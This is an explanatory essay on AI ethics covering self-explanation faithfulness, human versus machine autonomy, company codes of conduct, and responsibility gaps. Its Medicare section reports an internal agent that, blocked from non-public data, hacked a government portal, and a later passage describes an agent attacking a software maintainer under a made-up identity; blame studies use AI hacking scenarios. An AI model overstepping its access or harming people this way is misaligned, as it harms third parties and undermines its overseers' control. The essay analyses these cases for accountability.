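Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested whether adding the information a model cites as missing reverses its rejection. For example, a small open model asked which film's director died later might reject one film because its profile does not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death to that profile and asked again. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead. In one set-up, with three models and 387 items, cases where only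 the missing fact reversed the rejection were about 3.6 times as common as cases where only the irrelevant sentence did. He found no significant difference with three other models, or when the first three had six films to choose from instead of four. In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific defect, the profile already contained the information cited as missing. A lender relying on a model that made this mistake would ask an applicant for proof of income she had already sent.

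Larger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own prediction about it would change, and larger models succeeded more often. Mayne and colleagues also found that larger models did better among the open Qwen models, but they found no clear trend among the leading commercial ones. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) takes a more direct approach, rewarding a model for naming the factors that tests show influenced its answer and for leaving out the others. If this works, a bank could learn from the model that an applicant's religion had influenced its answer, and would then have to decide whether that was acceptable.

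## Autonomy: independent machines and self-governing people

The bank gave refused applicants full reasons, but they could still complain that steering them towards its costly credit line undermined their autonomy. Their complaint is about human autonomy, a person's effective capacity to govern their own life by their own values and reasons. Newspaper reports on "autonomous AI" are usually about machine autonomy, a machine's ability to work without anyone directing it.

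Machine autonomy and personal autonomy can increase together. For example, a car with automatic braking is no use to a woman whose epilepsy prevents her from driving, because it still needs a licensed driver. A driverless taxi, which is far more autonomous, lets her take a job across town without asking her brother for a lift. She gains autonomy because she still decides where to go and when.

A system with very little autonomy of its own can also do great damage to a person's autonomy. For example, an app might show a husband where his wife's phone is, but only when he opens it. If he questions her about every stop she makes, she may give up seeing her friends. More human control over the app would not help her, because the harm comes from her husband's control of it.

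An engineer who calls a vacuum cleaner autonomous means only that it sets its route from sensor readings, without anyone steering it. Its owner can't predict the route because she doesn't know what the sensors will detect, not because it has wishes that conflict with hers. But people who hear that a machine is autonomous may imagine that it has a will of its own, because the word means roughly that when it describes a person. Talk of machines that decide for themselves also draws attention away from the people who chose the machine's goal, gave it sensors and motors, and put it to use.

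This correction is useful, but it is more reassuring about vacuum cleaners than about AI agents, which use AI models to take actions such as browsing the web or running code. A vacuum cleaner cannot climb the stairs, whatever its software computes. An agent with a browser and a programming language can do much of what a person can do at a computer, so its designers cannot list all its possible actions in advance. Even without a will of its own, it could do something harmful that nobody foresaw. Whether anybody would then be to blame is a question about responsibility.

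### Machine autonomy as a design choice

Developers can decide how much an agent does alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as how far it is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper distinguishes this from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and uses "intention" loosely enough to cover software. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day and nobody checks its results. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

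Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, using the example of an agent that helps someone research the economic effects of generative AI in the United States. The agent has the same model and tools at every level.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and asks for help with single steps, such as summarising a report |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over the agent's work at any time |
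| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the plan and the findings, but cannot edit them directly |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and approves important steps |
| 5 | Observer | Watches a log of the agent's activity and can only switch it off |

A very capable agent can therefore work at level 1, and a weak one at level 5 if its task is simple. However, the test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy also partly measures capability. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement until it completes enough tasks. A weak agent that nobody can direct would fail the unaided run and so not be rated level 5, even though its user can do nothing except switch it off.

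The levels do not measure the user's autonomy. Level 2 may suit someone who wants to learn how to do research, and level 5 may suit someone who would rather spend the time on something else. The levels also leave out everyone except the user. If a bank moved its lending agent from level 5 to level 4, a loan officer could approve or reject the agent's decisions, but the applicant would benefit only if the officer did so carefully. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and approve everything, and this concern applies to any remedy that relies on human oversight.

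### Authenticity and agency

Policy documents that promise to protect human autonomy address different dangers. Some aim to prevent manipulation, and others aim to keep people in control of decisions. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, traces much of this disagreement to two dimensions of autonomy. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and motives are her own, not produced by manipulation or another distorting influence. Agency means that she can act on them, which requires meaningful options. Feng and colleagues use "agency" in a different sense, in which even a calculating program can have a little.

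Prunkl lists manipulation, deception and adaptive preferences as threats to authenticity. She lists the loss of opportunities, freedom or competence as threats to agency, along with paternalism (interfering with people against their will for their own good). One user of a job website could face several of these threats, and they would call for different responses.

Suppose the site detects that Maria worries about money late at night, and picks that moment to offer her an expensive training course. This is manipulation, because it exploits a weakness in her decision-making. The site's managers should stop the practice, and some places forbid the worst forms of manipulation by law. Telling Maria could also help, since a covert influence may stop working on someone who knows about it.

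Now suppose Maria trained as an electrician, but the site has shown her only office jobs for years, and she no longer wants to be an electrician. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. Jon Elster illustrated it with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides he doesn't want them. The site may not have exploited any weakness or hidden what it was doing, so there may be no manipulator to stop. Maria needs to see other kinds of work for long enough to find out whether they still appeal to her.

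If she does still want to be an electrician, but employers' screening software keeps rejecting her, her values are intact and further reflection would be useless. She needs the employers to change the software or give her another way to apply. If she has let the site write her applications for so long that she can't describe her own experience at an interview, she needs practice more than extra vacancies.

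Prunkl's example of a lost opportunity is a racially biased algorithm that keeps people from getting health care. The lost opportunity is a separate concern from the bias, though the example may seem to be only about fairness. If the algorithm underestimated every patient's needs to the same degree, the disparity would disappear, but patients would still miss care that affects what they can do with their lives.

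It is often hard to tell whether an influence has made someone less authentic, because everybody gets many of their values from parents, friends and books. Prunkl draws on the philosopher John Christman, who holds that a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it on critical reflection. This implies that developers can't identify manipulation just by watching what users do. Researchers filled some Facebook users' feeds with mostly negative posts, and those users then wrote more negative posts themselves. This shows that the researchers influenced them, but to learn whether the users accepted the influence, somebody would have had to tell them about it and ask.

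The fox is a problem for Christman's approach because it might think hard about the grapes and still not want them. Christman also requires the reflection to be free of distortion. But an investigator then has to decide which influences count as distortions, which is close to what the test was supposed to settle.

Agency raises a different problem, because every system removes some options. A car that will not exceed the speed limit takes away a choice, though few people would call it important. Prunkl therefore wants developers and policymakers to decide which freedoms and opportunities are essential, set out how a system affects them, and tell citizens about any trade-offs.

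### Could people accept the rules?

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, also start from autonomy, but they ask whether a system treats people with the respect that self-governing people deserve. Drawing on Kant, Rawls, Scanlon and Parfit, they argue that autonomous people can work out what matters to them and can also accept fair terms of cooperation, provided that others do the same. Respecting such people means treating them according to principles they could accept either because of what matters to them or as fair terms of cooperation. Under the resulting reasonable endorsement test, an action is permissible only if it follows principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse. For example, an incompetent teacher may hate a rule that gets her fired, but she can accept it as a fair term of cooperation if it accurately identifies incompetent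 teachers.

The public schools of Washington, DC, used a system called IMPACT to find such teachers. They fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2% in 2010 and 5% in 2011. Much of a teacher's score came from a value-added model, which is meant to isolate her contribution to her pupils' results in annual tests. Rubel and colleagues think that teachers could not reasonably endorse this, and give four reasons.

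One factor is reliability, meaning consistent accuracy. The American Statistical Association has warned that studies attribute only about 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores to teachers. Alyson Perschke did so well when evaluators watched her teach that they asked to film her as an example, but her score from the model lowered her overall rating to average. Another factor is responsibility. A teacher should not lose her job because her classroom has no air conditioning or her pupils are hungry. In the city's poorest ward, 88% of pupils came from low-income families. The stakes matter too, since teachers might welcome the same flawed scores as private feedback. The last factor is relative burden, because the system may have done the most harm to teachers in the poorest areas, where minority teachers tend to work.

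The stakes also explain why a tool can be acceptable for one use but not another. COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, uses defendants' answers to questions such as whether their parents separated. A defendant might accept those questions if his answers helped officials choose a treatment programme for him, but he could hardly accept them as grounds for a prison sentence. Yet a Wisconsin judge had a COMPAS report when sentencing a man named Loomis.

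Rubel and colleagues do not centre their book on fairness because they regard "fair" as a verdict that comes at the end of an argument. In their view, a system is fair because everyone could reasonably endorse it, so it would be circular to give fairness as a reason for endorsing it. They also think the word covers too much. A delicatessen that serves customers in order of their ticket numbers is formally fair, because it applies its rule equally. It may still be substantively unfair to a customer who cannot stand for long, because the rule leaves out a moral reason that applies to her. Calling a system fair or unfair doesn't identify which reasons are at issue, and the verdict may change when people use the system for something new.

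They nevertheless keep one part of fairness, which they call relative burden, and defend it with two imaginary versions of COMPAS. In the first, the police search Black people more often than white people, and the tool wrongly flags Black defendants about twice as often as white defendants. In the second, the police do not discriminate, and the tool wrongly flags everyone at the higher rate. The second version is worse for white defendants and no better for Black ones, but Rubel and colleagues find it less objectionable and conclude that uneven burdens matter in themselves. However, the conduct of the police also differs between the two versions, which weakens the example, because someone might object to the first only because of the discriminatory searches.

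The reasonable endorsement test and Prunkl's two dimensions can lead to different conclusions. Teresa Wagner, a teacher in Tennessee, lost a bonus because her evaluation included results in subjects she did not teach. She could not reasonably endorse that, although losing one bonus probably left her about as able to run her own life as before. Conversely, drivers who always follow satellite navigation may lose the ability to find their own way, which counts as a loss on Prunkl's account, but most would happily endorse relying on it.

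The drawback of the test is that it makes autonomy almost as broad as fairness. Reliability is close to what other writers call validity, and relative burden includes many of the disparities that bias auditors look for. A school district that learned only that its system failed to respect autonomy would still not know whether to fix the scores, lower the stakes or stop using the system.

### Autonomy within a profession

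A system can also affect the autonomy of the people who use it to make decisions about others. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) examine domain-specific autonomy, the capacity to govern one's own actions within a field of skill. A doctor could lose autonomy in diagnosing patients without losing any in the rest of her life. The three authors divide domain-specific autonomy into skilled competence and authenticity, whereas Prunkl lists the loss of skill as a threat to agency.

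Competence can suffer as soon as someone starts using an AI system. Radiologists learn to recognise when a patient has breathed during an MRI scan and spoiled the image. An AI system usually gives no comparable sign that its output is wrong, and its confidence score may be high even when it is wrong, so users struggle to know when to rely on it. Buijsman and colleagues suggest building in warnings, for example when a patient is very unlike the people in the training data.

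Skills can also fade. In a study by Wessel, financial professionals reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and were less able to do tasks without it. In another study, students gave their classmates better feedback when an AI tool prompted them, but wrote shorter and more generic comments after the researchers took the tool away. The second study was too short to show a loss of skill, but it suggests that the students had not learned to give better feedback on their own.

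Buijsman and colleagues do not think every such loss is bad. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may produce better software with an assistant than she did alone, and so be better able to achieve what she wants. They worry more about people losing the ability to make judgements and control their own values.

Their best evidence about values comes from an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society. Those who had help from a language model that favoured one side were more likely to argue for that side in their posts, and to take it when asked for their own opinion afterwards. Only 10% noticed the model's slant when it matched their existing view, and only 30% when it contradicted that view. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI system kept making the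 same kind of error as the system after they stopped using it.

Buijsman and colleagues infer that repeated use could gradually change a professional's values without her knowledge. They argue that such a change would not be authentic, because she must be able to become aware of her new values to judge whether they fit who she is. The experiments fall short of establishing this. They measured opinions and errors soon after a single encounter, not deeply held values after years of use. Most people in them did not notice the influence, but this does not show that they were unable to. Telling them about the slant might have enabled them to reconsider.

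NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted to them, threatens doctors' autonomy in a different way. It calculates a score using the patient's medicine purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor who knows about the patient's sick dog can see that the score is misleading. But doctors who prescribe more than the system advises may become known as overprescribers, and then risk losing their licences or even being prosecuted. The doctor still has her skill and values, but she has lost agency, in Prunkl's terms, because she cannot safely act on them. The patient may also lose pain relief.

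NarxCare has little machine autonomy, since it only produces a score and the doctor decides what to prescribe. To help the doctor, the authorities would have to stop treating disagreement with the system as a sign of misconduct. Better training or a clearer explanation of the score would do little.

### Two company documents from 2026

AI companies now use this vocabulary in their instructions for models. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a revision of its public description of how it wants its models to behave, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Human agency is one of the revision's five underlying values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is human autonomy, and it is broader than what Prunkl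 calls agency, because understanding and choosing also affect whether a person's decisions are her own.

OpenAI treats machine autonomy mainly as a matter of faithfulness to human intent. The company sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Faithfulness to a user's intent can conflict with her autonomy. If a student asks a model to write her essay, complying follows her instructions but may leave her less able to write. Refusing for her own good would be paternalistic, which also threatens her autonomy. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

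Microsoft AI released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026 for the models it develops itself. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document intended to keep humans in meaningful control and to guide development from 2027. According to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026), the draft sets boundaries for the models' behaviour, and with it Microsoft has joined calls for AI that remains under human control.

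Limits of this kind restrict machine autonomy, not people's freedom to run their own lives. They address the danger that a model will act against the wishes of the people in charge of it, who may not be the people whose lives it affects. A bank could supervise its model closely and be able to stop it at any moment, but this control would not help customers if the bank instructed the model to promote the most expensive loan.

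## Responsibility: blame, answers, compensation and duties of care

Even a company that can stop its model at any moment may not do so before the model harms someone. If nobody intended the harm, people will ask who is responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is. One of his examples was a system that learns to recognise lung cancer in biopsy samples. As Da Silva recounts in *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but took much less care over false alarms, which can cause a patient great distress and expense.

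### Matthias's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a machine keeps learning from its surroundings, nobody has enough control over what it does, and nobody can foresee it.
3. The machine itself cannot be to blame.
4. So when such a machine causes harm, nobody is to blame.

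Matthias called these cases responsibility gaps, because people can assign less responsibility than the harm seems to call for. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes the result as a dilemma in which society can either do without learning machines or accept that no person will be responsible for what they do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is too sweeping. The designers of the cancer system could foresee that some patients would get false alarms, since they had chosen to take fewer precautions against them, even though they could not foresee which patients. A man who drops bricks off a roof is to blame for the injuries even though he can't predict whom he will hit. Matthias's argument works better for kinds of harm that no careful person would have expected. Perhaps nobody is to blame, either,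 if the designers took every reasonable precaution, as when a well-tested medicine turns out to have a rare side effect.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Matthias was mainly concerned with culpability, which means being a fitting target of blame for a wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish three other kinds of responsibility that AI can weaken.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How AI can leave a gap |
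|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for a wrong because of what one intended, knew or controlled | A car crashes, and nobody could individually have predicted or prevented it |
| Moral accountability | A person's duty, in some circumstances, to explain her reasons and actions to others | A doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | The duty of public officials to explain their actions to a public forum | A government relies on a private company's system, and outsiders find it hard to scrutinise the company's analysts |
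| Active responsibility | The duty to pursue goals and values that society shares, including preventing harm | Engineers or managers think only about the technical benefits |

These gaps have different causes, so fixing one may not fix another. A more explainable model would help the doctor talk to her patient, but it wouldn't make a manager care about safety.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the culpability gap. Large organisations have always made it hard to find one person who is sufficiently at fault, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands. A partly automated car involves a driver, a manufacturer, several software companies, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards and issue licences. Machine learning makes the outcome harder to predict, but this network would be confusing even without it.

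Moral and public accountability are both forms of answerability, which means that others can properly demand one's reasons. People can be answerable without having done anything wrong, as when a friend asks why you turned down a job. "Accountability" is a less reliable word than "answerability" because writers use it for so many things. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles about non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability.

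### Who pays

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Suppose a legislature makes hospitals strictly liable for false alarms from their diagnostic software, so that they must pay for the harm however careful they have been. A patient who loses $9,000 in wages after a false alarm has to prove only that the software raised it and that it caused her loss. The court does not have to ask what anyone controlled or foresaw, so Matthias's argument does not block her claim, but the court can also compensate her without settling whether anyone wronged her.

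A person can also be culpable without being liable. An engineer who knew about a fault and hid it is to blame even if the statute makes only the hospital pay. A legislature may have good reasons to choose the hospital, such as that it can buy insurance or is in the best position to prevent mistakes.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can escape blame will have less reason to be careful. Liability can give them some incentive. If the hospital has 100 such false alarms a year, it pays out $900,000. Extra testing that cost $300,000 and prevented 40 of them would save $360,000 in payouts, so the hospital should pay for it even if nobody would blame it for the false alarms. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules are enough. A hospital could treat the payments as an ordinary business cost and never explain itself or apologise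 to a patient.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI AI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline drawn from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it hacked into the Medicare portal, which is run by the government agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

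OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

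Whether there is a culpability gap depends on whether the complaint is about the break-in or the delay. The break-in looks like the kind of case Matthias describes, since the agent's assignment was harmless and the agent found its own way to carry it out. But people at OpenAI had decided how to run it. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports the company's statement that this was an internal model, still in training, without the safeguards it applies to public products. If the people who made that decision had reason to expect that a blocked agent might start hacking, they can be blamed. If nobody could reasonably have expected it, Matthias may be right about this case. The public record does not show what they knew in June, so outsiders can't yet tell whether anyone is culpable for the break-in.

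The delay is a simpler case, because the people involved knew about the breach and could have reported it during the four weeks or more between OpenAI's internal record and its email. They may have had a good excuse, such as needing to check the facts, but it would not depend on a machine being unpredictable. Outsiders may be unable to identify who should have sent the email sooner, but that is the problem of many hands.

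OpenAI did answer for the breach, though late. Cranefield and Oren describe three phases of accountability, in which somebody gives information, an audience questions it, and the audience then judges and may impose a sanction. OpenAI gave information in its email and in a public apology on 28 September. In the apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. A parliamentary inquiry in Sydney questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company conceded it had botched its handling of the incident. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, noted that OpenAI's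 chief executive, Sam Altman, was absent.

Public accountability, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci define it, was the government's duty. Citizens could ask why the portal was vulnerable and why the warning took so long to pass between offices. The government published 18 recommendations from its review but withheld the findings, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. It released the emails and texts after a senator requested them. The partial gap in accountability came from official secrecy and slow communication, not from anything mysterious about the agent.

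The missing safeguards are the strongest evidence of a gap in active responsibility. OpenAI protected the models it sold more strictly than this one, although an internal model can still damage other people's computers if it can reach them. The company's review of old runs suggests that some of its staff took the duty to look for harm seriously. Services Australia also had duties, because it ran a public website that an intruder could enter without a password.

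Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) relays a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. Albanese gave no direct answer when a journalist asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. One of the 18 recommendations is to consider a new offence of "failure to prevent". It would apply when a model engages in harmful conduct and the company responsible for developing it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

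Under this proposal, a company that had taken reasonable steps would be innocent, so liability would not be strict. As described, the proposal would not require prosecutors to show that anybody intended a break-in. It therefore turns part of active responsibility into a legal duty. It also fits the complaint of Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, who said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to work. If Walsh is right, the hospital's calculation about extra testing would not apply to OpenAI. But punishing an executive is hard to justify unless that executive controlled or should have foreseen something relevant, which raises Matthias's question again.

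### Are there really gaps?

Da Silva defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under the leading theories and how much should be assigned according to our robust intuitions. On this definition, a storm leaves no gap if everyone took reasonable precautions. A woman whose house it destroys may want someone to blame, but few people would agree that anyone ought to be blamed. The definition also allows for gaps when several people are partly at fault. In 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly 200 people drowned. The official inquiry found that the company was extremely sloppy, yet the courts could not identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault for any penalty to seem adequate.

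Voting procedures can produce a responsibility gap without any machine or accident. Suppose a three-member committee will cut staff pay to fund safety measures only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions. Each member answers no to a different question, so each opposes the cut. But every question gets two yes votes out of three, so the cut goes ahead. Every member can then truthfully tell employees who feel wronged that she was against it.

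Da Silva also discusses a definition from Johannes Himmelreich that helps with the Medicare case. Himmelreich thinks a responsibility gap arises when something with only minimal agency does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. A human researcher who broke into the portal to finish an assignment on medical spending would clearly have been responsible. That may be why a rogue agent seems so different from a storm, but it doesn't show that nobody is responsible for what the agent did, which is the condition in dispute.

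Da Silva objects to grouping Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's four gaps together. If a government published a perfect explanation of how its software worked, public accountability would improve, but a culpability gap would remain. He would keep the term for the mismatch and treat the other problems separately. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that the four are distinct, but think that solving one often requires attention to another. For instance, engineers who never have to explain their goals may also lose sight of their duty to prevent harm. The dispute is partly about what to call the problems, and both sides deny that a single remedy could be enough.

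Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, identify three ways philosophers try to close or dismiss the gap. Some argue that the usual conditions for responsibility are met, for example because developers have more control than they admit. Others accept that nobody is responsible and say we should treat these cases as accidents and resist the urge to punish. A third group would loosen the conditions. According to Da Silva, Daniel Tigard also thinks that other practices, such as giving reasons, can deal with some apparent gaps. This may satisfy a patient who wants to know why the cancer system raised a false alarm, but not one who thinks somebody deserves to lose a job over it.

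Kiener claims in *AI and Responsibility* that there is an abundance of responsibility for AI, not a shortage, and by responsibility he means answerability. In his view, someone is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if she fulfilled the duty perfectly. He borrows an example from Bernard Williams about a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. A driver who called the death bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him would show disrespect for the child's parents. They are entitled to ask whether he was careful, and he owes them an answer, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed.

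Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach today but can't, the same reason now supports doing the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Kiener thinks the driver's duty to prevent accidents likewise leaves him with a duty to answer for the one he could not prevent. This differs from strict liability, because the driver can escape blame and legal penalties by showing that he was careful.

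If the lorry drives itself, Kiener looks for people in a position like the driver's among the engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users who played some part in the crash. Whether all of them are answerable depends on how much someone must contribute to a harm to count as causing it. A tester whose routine checks missed a rare fault is a less obvious cause of the death than a man at the wheel. Some philosophers would also deny that the human driver is answerable in the original case. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the child's death does not reflect the driver's judgement.

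Kiener and Matthias could both be right, since many people may owe an answer for a harm that nobody deserves blame for. But having many people who owe an answer may not help the victim much. Three organisations could have answered the loan applicant whose file contained someone else's missed payment, and each sent her to another.

### An older disagreement

Oimann and Tollon think philosophers keep arguing about responsibility gaps because they disagree about what responsibility is. One view is that facts such as what a person knew and controlled determine whether she is responsible, and that blaming her is appropriate only if it fits those facts. The other view, which comes from P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", is that our practice of holding people responsible, through reactions such as resentment, makes them responsible.

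On the first view, a gap can easily arise, because a machine may leave nobody with enough knowledge or control. On the second view, people can adapt their practices to new technology. Oimann and Tollon found no author who both believed in the gap and held the second view, but they examined only seven. A well-known objection to the second view is that toddlers would not become blameworthy if most people started blaming them for moral wrongs. Defenders of this view usually reply that a reaction also has to be fitting, but then they must explain what makes it fitting.

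*Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) argues, more radically, that talk of responsibility obscures the moral issues. On this account, responsibility gaps are an illusion that arises when people overlook the complexity of a situation and treat the tool as something like an agent. The government's press release about the Medicare breach partly supports this, since it described the software as a rogue agent that had infiltrated its websites. More precise questions, such as who removed a safeguard or who waited four weeks, are easier to investigate. But once investigators have established who did what, somebody still has to decide whether those people acted wrongly and what they owe to others.

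### Do people blame machines?

Anyone who follows Strawson has a reason to study how people react. Those who reject his view hold that such research shows only what people believe about responsibility, and that those beliefs may be wrong.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked 50 British and American participants to read about a user who tells an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the AI an average of 78.4 for blame and the user 45. They also thought the AI had contributed more to the losses (80.4 against 42.2) and was better able to foresee them (67.9 against 38.1).

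In a second experiment, Carro and Lagnado varied how much the AI decided for itself. They report recruiting 159 people, but their three groups add up to 162. The table shows the average blame.

| Version of the story | The AI | The user |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chooses both the aim and the hacking | 73.2 | 49.4 |

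Participants blamed the user less and the AI more when the AI chose the method. Letting the AI choose the aim as well made almost no further difference. Participants still blamed the user in the last version, even though the user had asked for neither the money nor the crime. The two averages add up to more than 100 in every row, so participants were not dividing a fixed amount of blame.

These ratings are hard to interpret. A person can blame an AI the way she might blame faulty brakes, without thinking that it deserves resentment. The stories also didn't mention a developer, so participants who wanted to blame the company may have rated the AI harshly instead. Carro and Lagnado added a developer in a later experiment. Participants judged the developer to be an important cause of the harm and gave the user a smaller causal role, but the AI's role did not shrink. This suggests that people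 were not simply using the AI as a stand-in for its maker.

The Medicare breach most resembles the second version of the story, because the aim was innocent and the agent chose the illegal method. But OpenAI both built the agent and set it to work, so there was no ordinary user to share the blame.

In other experiments, how much people blamed machines varied with the scenario. Carro and Lagnado cite two studies in which people blamed automated driving systems more than humans. In a study by Stuart and Kneer, however, people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same farming decision. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles in their own experiment, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking, participants consistently saw the human as the greater cause.

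### When the wrong person takes the blame

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots suddenly in charge of a confusing situation. They made serious mistakes, but public discussion of those mistakes could distract from how the automation had left them poorly prepared.

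The British postmasters were in a worse position, because the courts convicted them for shortages that a faulty computer system had falsely reported. Trying to close a responsibility gap, where too little blame is assigned, can create a moral crumple zone, where one person takes too much. Suppose a bank appoints a loan officer to sign off every automated refusal and gives her 300 files in an eight-hour day, which leaves 96 seconds for each. The bank can now name a responsible person to anyone who complains, but she has very little chance of catching a mistake.

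In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) investigate when nobody can be accountable, however hard everyone tries. Citing Elish, they warn against holding people accountable for what they cannot answer for. They reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals from an earlier project (13 in technical jobs, seven legal experts and seven who studied or managed the social side of AI) and combined them with 15 published papers. They identified 20 conditions that undermine accountability, including opacity, responsibility spread over too many people, and companies that benefit from the confusion.

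Two of the conditions came only from the interviews. Some practitioners said outright that nobody could impose sanctions on the actors involved. Others did not know about accountability standards or had no contact with them. Training might narrow this gap in active responsibility. The study shows which obstacles experts recognise, but not how common they are. Nguyen and colleagues found the participants through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and had originally interviewed them about accountability in general.

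Nguyen and colleagues then turned the conditions into 20 questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that anyone can run. One such agent had attacked a volunteer who maintains a software project after he rejected its contribution. They found 17 of the 20 conditions. The agent had used a made-up human identity and its operator could not be traced, so the only identifiable actor was the agent itself, which nobody could usefully punish or question.

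They call this kind of unaccountability "constitutive" because it results from how people, software and institutions fit together, and people cannot remove it by trying harder within that arrangement. They accept, however, that people can change the arrangement. If the project had accepted contributions only from agents whose operators had registered their names, the volunteer would have known whom to ask for an explanation. He might still have found that the operator neither intended nor expected the attack.

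## Schemes for sorting the concerns

Felten's four cases, Prunkl's two dimensions and the four responsibility gaps each sort the problems grouped under a single word. Other schemes try to cover AI ethics as a whole. Their starting points include the steps that lead from data to a decision, the kinds of harm that may follow, and the questions people can ask about power.

Four tests help to compare the schemes. Each complaint should belong in only one category, and every complaint should have a category. Two people should put the same complaint in the same category. Knowing the category should help someone decide what to do. A scheme can fail some of these tests and still be useful. For example, a library catalogue may list a book under two subjects because readers might look for it under either.

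### Evidence, effects and harms

In 2016 Mittelstadt and colleagues published a map of the ethics of algorithms, organised around the steps of a decision. An algorithm turns data into evidence, the evidence leads to an action, and the action affects people. Three of the map's six concerns are about the evidence, which may be inconclusive (too weak to justify the action), inscrutable (people can't see how the algorithm arrived at it) or misguided (the data behind it are poor). Two more are about the effects on people. These are unfair outcomes and "transformative effects", which include threats to autonomy and privacy. The last concern is traceability, or whether anyone can work out what caused a harm and who is responsible for it.

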